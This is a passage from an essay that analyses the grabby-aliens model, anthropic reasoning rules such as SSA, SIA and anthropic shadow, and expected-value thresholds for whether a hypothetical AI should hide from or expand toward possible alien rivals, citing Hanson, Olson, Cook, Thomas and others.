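Hanson and colleagues expect contact in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In their simulations with a power of six and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the waits runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from about 190 to 880 million years. These waits assume both sides expand and meet partway. An AI that stayed home would wait roughly twice as long for the others to arrive.

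The share of the universe that grabby civilizations control is also quite uncertain. In the slower case, the middle half of outcomes ranges from 17 to 68 per cent.

### Does the model explain the silence or assume it?

One commenter at Overcoming Bias built a separate version of the model and found that empty skies were fairly unlikely. With five hard steps and expansion at a quarter of the speed of light, the median civilization could see 20 others, together covering 17 per cent of its sky. At half the speed of light, it could still see two. Even with only one hard step, it could see two at a quarter of the speed of light. The commenter concluded that we are very early, we haven't searched well enough, or expansion is close to the speed of light, which seemed almost true by definition.

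Hanson replied that the results agreed with his own and were not tautologous. The paper's numbers support his claim of agreement. In its slower case, with expansion at half the speed of light, at least three quarters of grabby civilizations can see another as soon as they start. Hanson has also thanked Tristan Cook for carefully replicating and extending the model.

The complaint about tautology has some force, though. If we choose a high speed because the sky is empty, we can't then count the empty sky as a successful prediction. To treat the model fairly, we have to give every speed a probability before looking. If every speed up to that of light is equally likely and expanders control half the universe, the chance of seeing nobody, averaged over all speeds, is about 21 per cent. The empty sky therefore counts modestly against this version of the model, by a factor of about five compared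 with a universe without expanders.

Olson points out that every advanced civilization faces the same physics, so those that want as many resources as possible will probably all travel near the same practical speed limit. That limit is a question about spacecraft, so engineering could reduce the uncertainty. If the limit is very close to the speed of light, an empty-looking sky is hardly surprising even if such civilizations exist. If it is nearer 0.2*c*, an empty-looking sky practically rules out a universe half full of visible expanding civilizations.

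### How likely is a half-filled universe?

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out the hard steps. He assumes that self-spreading machines, or anything else that makes galaxies unavailable to observers like us, start at a constant rate after some chosen date. If they can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, one start per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. If they can start only from 7.3 billion years, filling half the universe at a tenth of the speed of light needs about one start per 240,000 galaxies. Hanson and colleagues' civilizations have to be more common than Kipping's fast ones to fill a similar share, largely because most of them start late.

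In Kipping's model, the share already filled is

1 − e^(−*kλ*),

where *λ* is the rate at which expanders start and *k* depends on their speed and on when they can begin. At the rate that fills half the universe, *kλ* is about 0.69. A rate ten times higher would fill 99.9 per cent, and a rate ten times lower would fill only 7 per cent. Since nobody knows the true rate to within many powers of ten, it would take some luck for it to fall in that range.

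Olson made a similar point in 2018. His highest plausible rate would fill about 63 per cent of the universe. He estimated the chance that the true rate is within a factor of ten of that maximum, using two very broad sets of assumptions about the rate. One gave about 3 to 10 per cent, and the other, which had an extremely low minimum rate, gave only about 0.1 per cent. If the rate is far below the maximum, there are hardly any expanders, so we should expect to see none, whatever their speed.

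Hanson and colleagues reach the estimate of 40 to 50 per cent by assuming both that fast expansion is possible and that our date is typical of grabby births. An AI that rejects the second assumption could reasonably think that such rivals are much rarer. Kipping notes that a half-filled universe may be less of a coincidence than it looks, depending on how one weighs hypotheses by the number of observers they contain.

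### Were there any hard steps?

The puzzle of why we appeared so early depends heavily on the hard-steps model, which some scientists reject. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) revisit Carter's original reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. Carter thought that if evolution usually needed much less time than that, we should have appeared sooner, since there was no obvious reason for a delay. He concluded that evolution usually needs much longer than a star lasts.

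Mills and colleagues suggest that the delay may have occurred because Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex cells, then for animals, and finally for humans until slow environmental changes made each of them possible. If so, life like ours could be a probable outcome on a planet like Earth, but one that takes billions of years.

Defenders of hard steps point out that innovations such as complex cells seem to have happened only once, as expected if they were very improbable. Mills and colleagues offered other explanations in 2025. The first organisms to succeed may have taken up the available resources and prevented later attempts. Life may also have destroyed the conditions that allowed an innovation, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and ended the chemistry in which life had begun.

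Evidence of other attempts may also have disappeared. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants and long after it. Only three species with these structures are known. If such a small group had evolved a billion years ago and died out, we would almost certainly not know that this innovation had happened twice.

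Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and it still has defenders. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) accepts that a biological innovation may take hundreds of millions of years to transform a planet, but thinks some of the innovations were still improbable. When he adds these delays to the model, only two or three hard steps fit into Earth's history.

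Having fewer steps would weaken the puzzle but might not remove it. With two steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is 100 times as likely to produce observers, compared with a million times as likely with six steps. Hanson and colleagues still find that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

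If there were no hard steps, the main reason to believe in a deadline would largely disappear. But the geometry would stay the same, since Olson's formula doesn't use the hard-steps model. There might also be more civilizations like ours, and so more chances for one of them to expand. Rejecting hard steps therefore doesn't make it safe to assume there are no fast expanders.

### Would anyone really expand like this?

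Moore (2022), reviewing the grabby-aliens paper for Centauri Dreams, finds some of its assumptions questionable but considers it a useful framework. One of his readers objects that the paper's aliens behave like Victorian colonists, and that other intelligent animals, such as crows and octopuses, don't spread as modern humans do. Another reader replies that the typical alien needn't want to expand, because a few that do will eventually take the space that the others leave.

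Selection may also favor speed, even if no one plans to expand quickly. A commenter at Overcoming Bias gives the example of cane toads in Australia. The toads at the front of the invasion have longer legs because the fastest ones get there first. Similarly, if groups within a civilization spread at different speeds, the fastest would make up its frontier. This would not apply to a single AI that kept firm control of all its machines, but such an AI could decide to expand quickly.

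Both arguments assume that somebody gets started, which hunters might prevent if they struck early enough.

### What hiding can do against a fast expander

Hiding gives an AI little protection from a civilization that takes every star in its path. In terms of Changkun's condition, being visible barely raises the chance of being found and destroyed, because the rival will reach the Sun anyway.

If an AI's construction were visible, an expanding rival would have some warning of it. Suppose the rival's frontier is now a billion light years away and approaching at 0.9*c*. Light from an AI that started large-scale construction today would meet the frontier in about 526 million years, and the frontier would need another 585 million to reach the Sun. The rival could use that time to prepare for a conflict, though it might hardly need to, because it would already have a vast territory.

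Hiding might still help if the expander overlooked small things or tolerated them. Hanson and colleagues leave open what happens when grabby civilizations meet and whether they allow others to live inside their borders. A rival that wanted only stars might miss a cold machine drifting between them. The AI would then survive, but it would be surrounded by a much stronger power and have to stay hidden indefinitely.

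A rival might also spread without being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that the grabby-aliens model limits how densely expanding civilizations can be spaced, but doesn't accept that they must be conspicuous. Their machines could cross galaxies without capturing most of the starlight. A commenter at Overcoming Bias suggests that such civilizations might spread first and exploit the resources later, so their probes could already be in the Milky Way, unnoticed.

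If so, silence is weaker evidence about how fast rivals expand, since even slow ones could be on their way unseen. Hanson and colleagues allow that a civilization might change its territory only subtly, and suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky. Quiet expansion also weakens the argument from our own existence if the machines don't prevent new civilizations from arising. But it adds little to the case for hiding, since the probes might already be in the Solar System.

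### Why quiet civilizations would also be rare

Hanson and colleagues' model also bears on the rivals that dark-forest caution is meant to avoid. They assume that every grabby civilization begins as a quiet one, which doesn't expand, doesn't last or doesn't visibly change its surroundings. If one in *R* quiet civilizations becomes grabby, there are *R* quiet ones for each grabby one. The model fixes how common grabby civilizations are, so the number of quiet ones depends on *R*.

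As a rough calculation, suppose there is one grabby civilization for every ten million average galaxies, which is within the model's range. The Milky Way has about as many stars as 1,000 average galaxies, so its expected share is one ten-thousandth of a grabby civilization. We would then expect one quiet civilization in the Milky Way only if *R* were about 10,000.

The paper's simulations give similar results. With a power of six and expansion near the speed of light, *R* has to be over 10,000 before we should expect one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one that is active there now, *R* has to be over ten million, if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. To expect one anywhere in the universe whose light from when it was active is reaching us now, *R* has to be over 1,000. Slower expansion lowers these requirements. At half the speed of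 light, the figure for our galaxy's whole history falls by a factor of eight, to about 1,250.

Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading to the stars should therefore expect very few quiet neighbours. In a Twitter poll run by one of the paper's co-authors, the median answer for humanity implied an *R* of about 2.5. If that were typical of civilizations at our stage, the expected number of earlier ones in the Milky Way would be 2.5 divided by 10,000, or 1/4,000.

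The hidden rivals that an AI fears are supposed to survive for a very long time. If quiet civilizations last indefinitely, every one that ever arose still exists, so the relevant threshold for *R* is about 10,000 rather than ten million. The thousand hidden rivals in the earlier examples would then require an *R* a thousand times that, or about ten million.

A high *R* is not by itself evidence of hunters. Someone who believes in the dark forest might accept that only one civilization in ten million ever expands, and suppose that nearly all the others hide from fear. But many of the others may have died out or lost interest in space. The common cause that keeps civilizations hidden also can't work everywhere, because the model requires some of them to become loud. It might still work throughout one galaxy, for example if a single power enforced silence there.

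The limit on quiet civilizations holds only if grabby ones exist and are about as common as the model implies. Someone who believes in hidden rivals can reject the limit by denying that any civilization expands. But without expansion, there is no deadline for civilizations like ours to appear, so if humanity is early, something else must explain why.

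## How does our own survival and existence bias the evidence?

When we ask whether humanity appeared early, we treat our own existence as evidence, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. The difficulty is an observation-selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Nobody on Earth would be studying the sky if intelligent life had never evolved here, or if hunters had destroyed the planet long ago. An AI has to decide how much its estimate of the danger should change because intelligent life did evolve here and Earth has survived.

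### Two rules for counting observers

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. Anna wakes up in a closed room, knowing all this. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of the observers who actually exist in one's reference class, the group with which one compares oneself. Everyone the machine creates wakes up in a closed room, however the coin lands, so Anna learns nothing about the coin from waking up and should think heads and tails equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should also weight each outcome by the number of people in her situation. The machine creates ten such people on tails and one on heads, so she should give heads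 a probability of 1 in 11.

Anna now opens the door and sees that she is in room 1. Under SSA, she was certain to be there if the coin landed heads and had a one-in-ten chance if it landed tails, so her probability for heads rises to 10 in 11. Under SIA, it goes back to a half, because exactly one person is in room 1 either way. In general, a hypothesis ends up with a weight of

SIA: prior × observers in one's situation

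SSA: prior × observers in one's situation / all observers in the reference class.

Both rules have odd results. Under SIA, Anna should be 91 per cent confident of tails simply because she exists, while under SSA she should be 91 per cent confident of heads because her room number is low. Applied to humanity, SSA leads to the doomsday argument, in which our place among the first hundred billion or so humans is evidence that there will not be vastly more.

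### Hidden rivals under each rule

In the worked example, the odds of perfectly hidden rivals versus no rivals were 1 to 6 after observing silence. Suppose a universe with hidden rivals contains 1,000 times as many civilizations that see an empty sky as one without rivals. SIA then multiplies the odds by 1,000, to about 167 to 1 in favour of hidden rivals.

SSA need not give the same answer. If the reference class is civilizations at about our stage, all of them see an empty sky in both universes, so the odds stay at 1 to 6. A wider class could even lower the odds of hidden rivals. Suppose it includes old, hidden civilizations that know about their neighbours, and that these make up nine-tenths of the class in the crowded universe and none of it in the emptier one. Only a tenth of the crowded universe's observers would then be in our situation, so the odds would fall to 1 to 60.

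These figures assume that rivals hide perfectly. The table shows what happens if a thousand rivals hide less reliably. It uses the narrow reference class for SSA.

| How the rivals hide | Odds of hidden to absent, SSA | Odds of hidden to absent, SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1 to 6 | 167 to 1 |
| With a 10% chance of a common cause that works perfectly | 1 to 60 | 17 to 1 |
| Independently, each with a 99% chance of success | 1 to 140,000 | 1 to 140 |

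Even SIA doesn't make a thousand independent hiders likely. It gives more weight to larger numbers, but each extra hider makes a silent sky less probable. If each has a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden, the combined effect peaks at about 100 hiders, for which the odds would be about 6 to 1 in favour.

The factor of 1,000 is also a count of civilizations like ours, and the number of rivals could be quite different. Hunters reduce the factor by killing the young civilizations counted under SIA. If they destroy 99 in every 100 before those civilizations can survey the sky, the factor falls to 10, and the odds under perfect hiding fall from 167:1 to about 1.7:1.

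### What else SIA favours

SIA favours any explanation of the silence that leaves many civilizations like ours looking at an empty sky. Civilizations might be common but destroy themselves early. The worked example counted that as absence, because dead civilizations aren't rivals. Suppose that, of the 60 per cent it gave to absence, 50 points belong to a universe where civilizations are rare and 10 to one where they are common but die young. If the last of these also contains 1,000 times as many civilizations like ours, the weights become

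hidden rivals: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100

rare civilizations: 0.50 × 1 = 0.5

common civilizations that die young: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100.

The odds that hidden rivals exist are then about even. If early death had only one of the 60 points, the odds would be only about 9 to 1. An AI that reaches 167 to 1 has therefore assumed that civilizations can be common only if they hide.

Grabby civilizations stop others from arising in their territory, so SIA on its own counts against them, especially fast ones, which take the most space. But SIA also favours a universe with many civilizations, some of which would presumably expand. We would probably see them if they expanded slowly. Given both SIA and the silence, it therefore remains quite plausible that there are distant civilizations expanding too fast for us to see.

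The best-known objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run a test to decide between two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people think the philosopher is too sure. An AI that used SIA could become just as sure of hidden rivals. It would favor a billion rivals over a thousand by a million to one, unless its priors or the silence counted against the larger number.

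*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* accepts this kind of reasoning and applies it to the idea that life spreads between stars. Civilizations might be a billion times as numerous if life can spread this way, so we probably live in a universe where it does. Life should then be common in our galaxy even if it rarely begins, which makes the silence harder to explain. One explanation would be a filter that stops most civilizations after they reach our stage.

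### How the rules come out in published models

Olson and Ord worked out what SIA implies about civilizations that expand between galaxies. Let *q* be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand, and *v* its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Nobody knows how often civilizations like ours arise, so Olson and Ord spread their prior for this rate evenly over many powers of ten. SIA then weights each possibility by

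rate at which civilizations like ours arise × share of the universe still untouched.

A higher rate increases the first factor but reduces the second, because some of the extra civilizations expand. The product is greatest when expanding civilizations fill about 63 per cent of the universe. If *q* or *v* is low, many more civilizations like ours can arise before that happens. SIA therefore divides the prior for each value of *q* by *q*, and the prior for each value of *v* by *v*³.

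This can have a dramatic effect. Someone who thought 0.1*c* and 0.9*c* equally likely as the practical speed limit would become 99.9 per cent confident of 0.1*c*. Failing to see any expanding civilizations pushes the estimate back up, because slow ones should be visible. If a survey would have noticed a fraction *f* of the visible ones and found none, the divisor for *v* becomes

*v*³ + *f*(1 − *v*³).

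If the survey would have detected a tenth of them, confidence in the slower speed falls to 88 per cent. With a perfect survey, it falls back to 50 per cent.

No survey can do the same for *q*. Olson and Ord separate the obstacles to expansion, such as surviving and then choosing to expand, and find that SIA makes each look harder to overcome. Hunters who strike anyone that starts to spread would be another obstacle. SIA therefore raises the estimated danger from hunters, but it raises the estimates for extinction and loss of interest in the same way. A civilization could return to its original estimate only after it had succeeded in expanding, which would be too late to help it decide whether to expand.

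Olson and Ord suggest a way to test this reasoning. If engineers find that very fast spacecraft are practical, that would discredit SIA's prediction about speed, and therefore also its pessimistic prediction about survival.

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, assumed that probes could travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and excluded civilizations that deliberately hide. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we would almost certainly meet other civilizations if we left the galaxy. By the time probes from Earth arrived, others would on average have colonized 95 per cent of the space the probes could reach. Only about 1.5 per cent would stay empty forever if we never colonized it. The rivals that SIA makes nearly certain in this model are expanding civilizations in other galaxies, and hiding would give an AI little protection from them.

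Tristan Cook compared the rules in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Cook used three sets of priors about how easily civilizations arise, and accounted for our date, Earth's habitable lifetime and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. The table shows the probability that we are alone in the observable universe. For the decision approach, the figures show how far an agent should act as if it were alone.

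| Rule | Optimistic prior | Balanced prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, leaving out observers in grabby civilizations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Decision approach, total value | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decision approach, average value | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of rule matters far more than the choice of prior. The same kind of universe best fits our observations under SIA and the first version of SSA. It has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they control 22 per cent of that volume. But SSA also allows many universes in which we are alone, and their combined probability is higher than that of the crowded ones.

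Cook prefers the decision approach, which sets how much each possible universe should count when an agent makes a choice. Exact copies of an agent all choose alike, so its choice has more effect in a universe with more copies. An agent maximizing total value should count the copies whose civilizations will expand and multiply by the space each will get. It should act as if others almost certainly exist. An agent that cares about average value also has to divide by everybody's resources, so its choice matters most if it is alone.

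The decision approach usually leads to the same choices as SIA when the agent cares about total value, but the two can differ. A commenter on Finnveden's post compares a theory on which only Earth has life, and is certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50 per cent chance of life. SIA favours the first by 2 to 1. The decision approach gives much more weight to the second if beings on other planets reason as we do.

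Cook also considers a future in which grabby civilizations fight over everything within reach and the losers get nothing. If this is very likely, the advice changes again: even an agent that cares about total value should act as if there were no others, because it can expect to achieve much less where they exist. This is nearly the opposite of dark-forest caution. However, the model covers only rivals that expand and only these two kinds of values, so an AI that simply wanted to survive might choose differently.

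### Is the argument from earliness sound?

Hanson and colleagues' argument that grabby civilizations are common depends on treating the date humanity appeared as typical of civilizations that haven't started to expand. Cook identifies this as the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with grabby observers left out of the reference class. But in Cook's model with balanced priors, the same rule gives an 85 per cent chance that we are alone.

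Cook thinks they changed reference class halfway through. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compared Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, around 5 billion years. Three to eight steps would make our timing typical among those planets. To show that we are early, they then compared us with civilizations on all planets, including those that may last for trillions of years. If they had used only the first group, we would not look especially early, because star formation is declining and all life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years. If they had used only the second group, the date of our appearance would be evidence that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are barren.

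Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (Overcoming Bias) that this mostly repeats his own point that, without a deadline set by grabby civilizations, we have to accept few hard steps or short habitable lifetimes. He also blames Cook's priors. Cook's median for the longest time any planet stays habitable is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. When Cook tried a median of 500 billion instead, the probability that we are alone fell from 85 to about 58 per cent.

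A deadline solves only part of the problem. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations filled the universe at 20 billion. A planet around a small star could have had 15 billion years to produce observers, three times as long as a planet like Earth would have. With six hard steps, it would be about 700 times as likely to produce them. We would still be unusual, though much less so than without a deadline.

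The SSA argument for grabby civilizations therefore depends heavily on whether small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, we aren't very early, and SSA gives little reason to believe in grabby civilizations. If they certainly can, Cook agrees that SSA makes such civilizations likely. An AI could study this with telescopes without revealing itself.

Barta (2023) raises a different problem in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*. If grabby civilizations fill the universe with observers, then most observers live in grabby civilizations. Under SSA, we should expect to be among them, but we aren't. The hypothesis makes us typical among young civilizations only by making us very atypical among observers. Barta considers several ways out, including leaving grabby observers out of the reference class. But if we can exclude them for being unlike us, we can also exclude observers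 around small stars, and then the puzzle disappears.

Another way out is that expansion may be the work of machines that aren't observers. Barta finds this unappealing, since even a tiny number of observers per star would make an enormous population. The idea is less strange if AIs do the expanding, but then it depends on whether those AIs count as observers, which nobody knows.

### What Earth's survival shows

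Earth has been visibly alive for about two billion years, and no hunter has destroyed it. Suppose there are hunters who strike planets like ours at random, on average once every billion years. The chance that a planet would escape for two billion years is

e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

Without hunters, Earth would certainly have escaped them. Ordinary updating therefore favours safety by 1/0.135, or 7.4 to 1.

The objection is that a destroyed Earth would have no one on it to do this calculation. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this hides some past dangers from us. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, and *Q* the chance that humans or their ancestors survive it. Among histories with survivors, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

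*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 1 in 11, so survivors would find traces of the catastrophe 5.5 times less often than it happens. The discrepancy grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that nobody could survive. An attack by a hunter that always leaves no survivors is such an event. On their view, two billion years without an attack would give us no information about how common such hunters are.

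Ćirković and colleagues do accept evidence from elsewhere. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole by counting nearby objects, regardless of Earth's history. They also endorse a method that uses Earth's age. If some disaster regularly and permanently sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. This method would work for hunters who sterilized whole regions but not for those who sterilized planets one at a time, because a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers would then be the same whenever it formed.

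Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival counts as evidence. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't have had different evidence. Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the history of eruptions on Earth. She would have found out if an eruption had killed everyone there, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows about both planets. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should reach the same conclusion.

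The figure of 5.5 is correct but misleading. Suppose Earth's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which life survived. The chance of surviving that eruption is 0.1 whatever *P* is, so the likelihood of the record is proportional to

*P*(1 − *P*)¹⁰.

Suppose an eruption has probability *P* in each period. A planet is about 72 times as likely to have survivors who find one eruption in 11 periods if *P* is 1 in 11 as it is if *P* is 1 in 2. If *P* were 1 in 2, survivors would typically find one eruption in 11 periods, but only about one planet in 700 would have any survivors. Thomas explains that Ćirković and colleagues take our survival for granted and so overlook it as evidence.

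Thomas makes the same reply to a worry about our species. Humans may have needed most of their 200,000 years to become able to study their own past, so any humans who study it will find a long history without extinction. But that history is still evidence, because it is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, also rejects the correction, although its author says they are extremely uncertain.

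Thomas's case is persuasive, but it assumes that we should match our beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Someone who uses SSA might not accept this. In a large universe, some planets will escape even if hunters are common, and everyone who can ask the question lives on one of them. If the reference class contains only such people, SSA implies, as the shadow argument does, that survival is no evidence about how common hunters are. SIA supports Thomas's conclusion, because safer universes contain more survivors.

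An AI can't consistently apply only the parts of each rule that favour hidden rivals. Suppose a universe with hidden rivals would have 1,000 times as many civilizations like ours if nobody attacked them, but hunters strike living planets once every billion years. SIA multiplies the odds by 1,000 for the extra civilizations and then by 0.135 for the chance of surviving the strikes, which gives about 23 to 1 in favour of hidden rivals. SSA with the narrow reference class leaves the odds at 1 to 6, and ordinary updating without SIA lowers them to 1 to 44. The AI could keep odds of 167 to 1 only by counting the extra civilizations and ignoring the losses to hunters.

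### What the hunters are looking for

The two billion years count as evidence only against hunters who attack any living planet, with or without technology, and only from the time those hunters came within range. If they arrived 100 million years ago and strike once every billion years on average, Earth had a 90 per cent chance of escaping, so its survival favours safety by only 1.1 to 1.

Hunters who look for technology have had about a century to notice us. Even if their weapons travel at nearly the speed of light, a radio signal sent 100 years ago could have provoked a strike by now only from within about 50 light years. About 2,000 stars lie within that distance, roughly one in 100 million of those in the Milky Way. Our survival so far is therefore almost no evidence against hunters further away, unless they already have a probe in the Solar System. It is better evidence against hunters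 who do, especially if the probe is programmed to attack at the first sign of radio.

Earth has never built a Dyson sphere, so its survival is no evidence against hunters who respond only to conspicuous projects. Those are the hunters that staying small protects against best, so an AI thinking of building around the Sun shouldn't take much reassurance from the 7.4 to 1 figure, even if Thomas is right.

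### Does an AI inherit these biases?

An AI built by humans wouldn't exist if hunters had destroyed Earth, so, like us, it can't find such a disaster in its past. The fossils, telescope images and books it learns from all come from a planet that survived. The same limit applies even if the AI isn't conscious. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of reasoning applies to anything subject to uncertain selection, not just to observers. If the shadow argument is right, it applies to the AI as well as to us, but if Thomas is right, the AI should treat Earth's survival as evidence, just as Jack and Jill should.

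The AI could avoid much of this dispute by studying other planets. Its existence doesn't depend on whether life survived around some other star, so its own survival wouldn't bias a survey of living planets in the same way. If hunters destroy planets once life becomes visible, old living planets should be much rarer than young ones. Natural disasters could produce a similar pattern, but the survey would put an upper limit on how often anything sterilizes a planet. It couldn't reveal hunters who wait for large-scale construction before they attack.

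The AI's existence is also slightly different evidence from ours. Under SIA, it should count AIs in its own situation, so a civilization that died before building one no longer counts. Suppose only one in 100 civilizations that die young builds such an AI first, while every civilization that doesn't die young builds one. The weight for early death then falls from 100 to 1, while the other two weights stay at 100 and 0.5. Early death becomes a much less likely explanation for the silence, and the odds that hidden rivals exist rise from about even to 67 to 1.

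But a universe full of AIs might also look empty because they don't want to expand or find travel between the stars impractical. If the AI moves 10 of the points for rare civilizations to a universe full of harmless AIs that stay at home, the odds of hidden rivals return to about even.

SSA gives the AI less guidance, because it doesn't specify whether an AI should compare itself with humans, with all AIs or only with programs like itself. If the AI compares itself with every AI that will ever exist, it faces Barta's problem, because it would be surprisingly early in any future with vast numbers of AIs. Running many copies of itself doesn't change the odds as long as it would run the same number under each hypothesis.

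Which rule the AI uses may depend on its builders. Cook thinks the results matter most for the design of advanced AI, because its values and way of making decisions may be fixed early and last. In Cook's model, an AI built to use SIA would be almost certain that others exist somewhere in the observable universe, while one built to use SSA would think it was probably alone.

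## How small must the danger be before expansion beats hiding?

How small the danger must be depends on what the AI wants. An AI that values its survival a million times more than anything it could gain by expanding should hide unless the chance of a hunter is below about three in a million. An AI that wants as many resources as possible might do better to expand even if expanding carried an 89 per cent chance of destruction.

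### Two break-even points

Changkun's condition for hiding comes from comparing two expected values. Let *b* be the chance that something destroys the AI even if no rival detects it, and *r* the further chance of destruction once a rival does. The chance of detection is *D* if the AI is visible and *d* if it hides. Destruction costs it *M*, being visible gains it *G*, and hiding costs it *C*. Then

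value of being visible = *G* − (*b* + *D* × *r*) × *M*

value of hiding = −*C* − (*b* + *d* × *r*) × *M*.

Since *b* appears in both, it cancels, and hiding is better when

(*D* − *d*) × *r* × *M* > *G* + *C*.

The risk *r* has two parts, the probability *h* that there is a hunter within reach and the probability *q* that its strike succeeds. Putting *h* × *q* in place of *r* gives the break-even probability of a hunter:

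*h* = (*G* + *C*) / ((*D* − *d*) × *q* × *M*).

Suppose being visible raises the chance of detection by 0.5, strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and *M* is a million times *G* + *C*. The break-even probability is 1/(0.5 × 0.7 × 1,000,000), or about 3 in a million. Only hunters that hiding would fool count towards *h*.

The break-even probability is tiny almost entirely because the loss is assumed to be a million times the gain. If the loss were 1,000 times the gain, the break-even probability would be about 0.3 per cent, and if it were ten times the gain, 29 per cent. If the loss were less than about three times the gain, the AI should expand even if it were certain that a hunter was there.

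Now consider an AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as many stars are twice as good. Let staying at home be worth 1, successful expansion *V*, and destruction 0. If expansion brings a probability *p* of total destruction and hiding is safe, expansion is worth (1 − *p*) × *V* on average. It beats hiding when

*p* < 1 − 1/*V*.

For *V* = 10, the limit is 90 per cent.

The two AIs follow the same rule. The linear AI should hide when *p* × *V* > *V* − 1, which is Changkun's condition with *V* as the loss and *V* − 1 as the gain. For *V* = 10, the loss is only 1.1 times the gain, because most of what the AI could lose is what it hopes to gain by expanding. The loss would be a million times the gain only if expansion added about a millionth to what the AI already had.

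Ten is also a very low value for *V*. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the sunlight reaching Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's total output at 4 × 10²⁶. For an AI that lives on Earth's sunlight, capturing the Sun's whole output would make *V* about two billion. Capturing all the galaxies still within reach would multiply that by another 10²⁰. A strictly linear AI would accept near-certain destruction for a small chance of gaining that much, and it would keep taking such risks. If it twice took an 89 per cent risk of destruction to multiply its resources by ten, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving both. Its average result would look good only because of the rare cases in which it survived.

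### Which AIs would a silent sky persuade?

Suppose that silence lowers the probability of a hunter from 30 to 10 per cent. The AI that values survival a million times more than expansion would hide either way. For the linear AI, a hunter adds 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percentage points, to the chance of destruction, so the danger falls from 10.5 to 3.5 per cent. It would expand in both cases, because both figures are far below its limit.

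A much larger update might not change the cautious AI's mind either. With a thousand independent hiders, silence left odds of 140,000 to 1 against hidden rivals, a probability of about 7 in a million. If the thousand were sure to include at least one hunter, the risk would still be more than twice the AI's limit. The linear AI is equally hard to persuade to hide. The self-indication assumption could raise the odds of hidden rivals to 167 to 1 in favour, but even if those rivals were certain to include a hunter, this AI's chance of destruction would be only 35 per cent.

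Many possible AIs fall between these two. An AI has *bounded utility* if there is a limit to how well things can go by its own standards, however many stars it gets. If it already has a share *s* of that maximum at home, expansion can multiply that value by at most 1/*s*, so the AI should hide when the chance of destruction is above 1 − *s*. The table uses the same illustrative figures for detection and strikes.

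| Share of its maximum the AI has at home | Loss compared with gain | Hide if the chance of a hunter is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | never |
| 50% | 2 times | never |
| 90% | 10 times | 29% |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.9% |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 times | 3 in a million |

A fall in the danger from 30 to 10 per cent changes the decision only if the AI has between 89.5 and 96.5 per cent of its maximum at home. Any other AI in this model has aims that lead it to the same choice before and after it looks at the sky.

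This makes dark-forest caution look less impressive. It suits AIs that have almost everything they want at home, but those AIs had little reason to expand anyway. AIs that would otherwise build around every star have the weakest reason to follow it.

One might reply that Liu's first axiom puts survival above everything else an AI wants. Changkun formalizes the axiom as a ranking in which any outcome where a civilization survives is better than any where it doesn't. Suppose dying subtracts *M* from an outcome's value, and everything else can add or subtract at most *B*. Then the worst outcome with survival is worth −*B*, and the best without it is worth *B* − *M*. The axiom holds as long as *M* is more than 2*B*.

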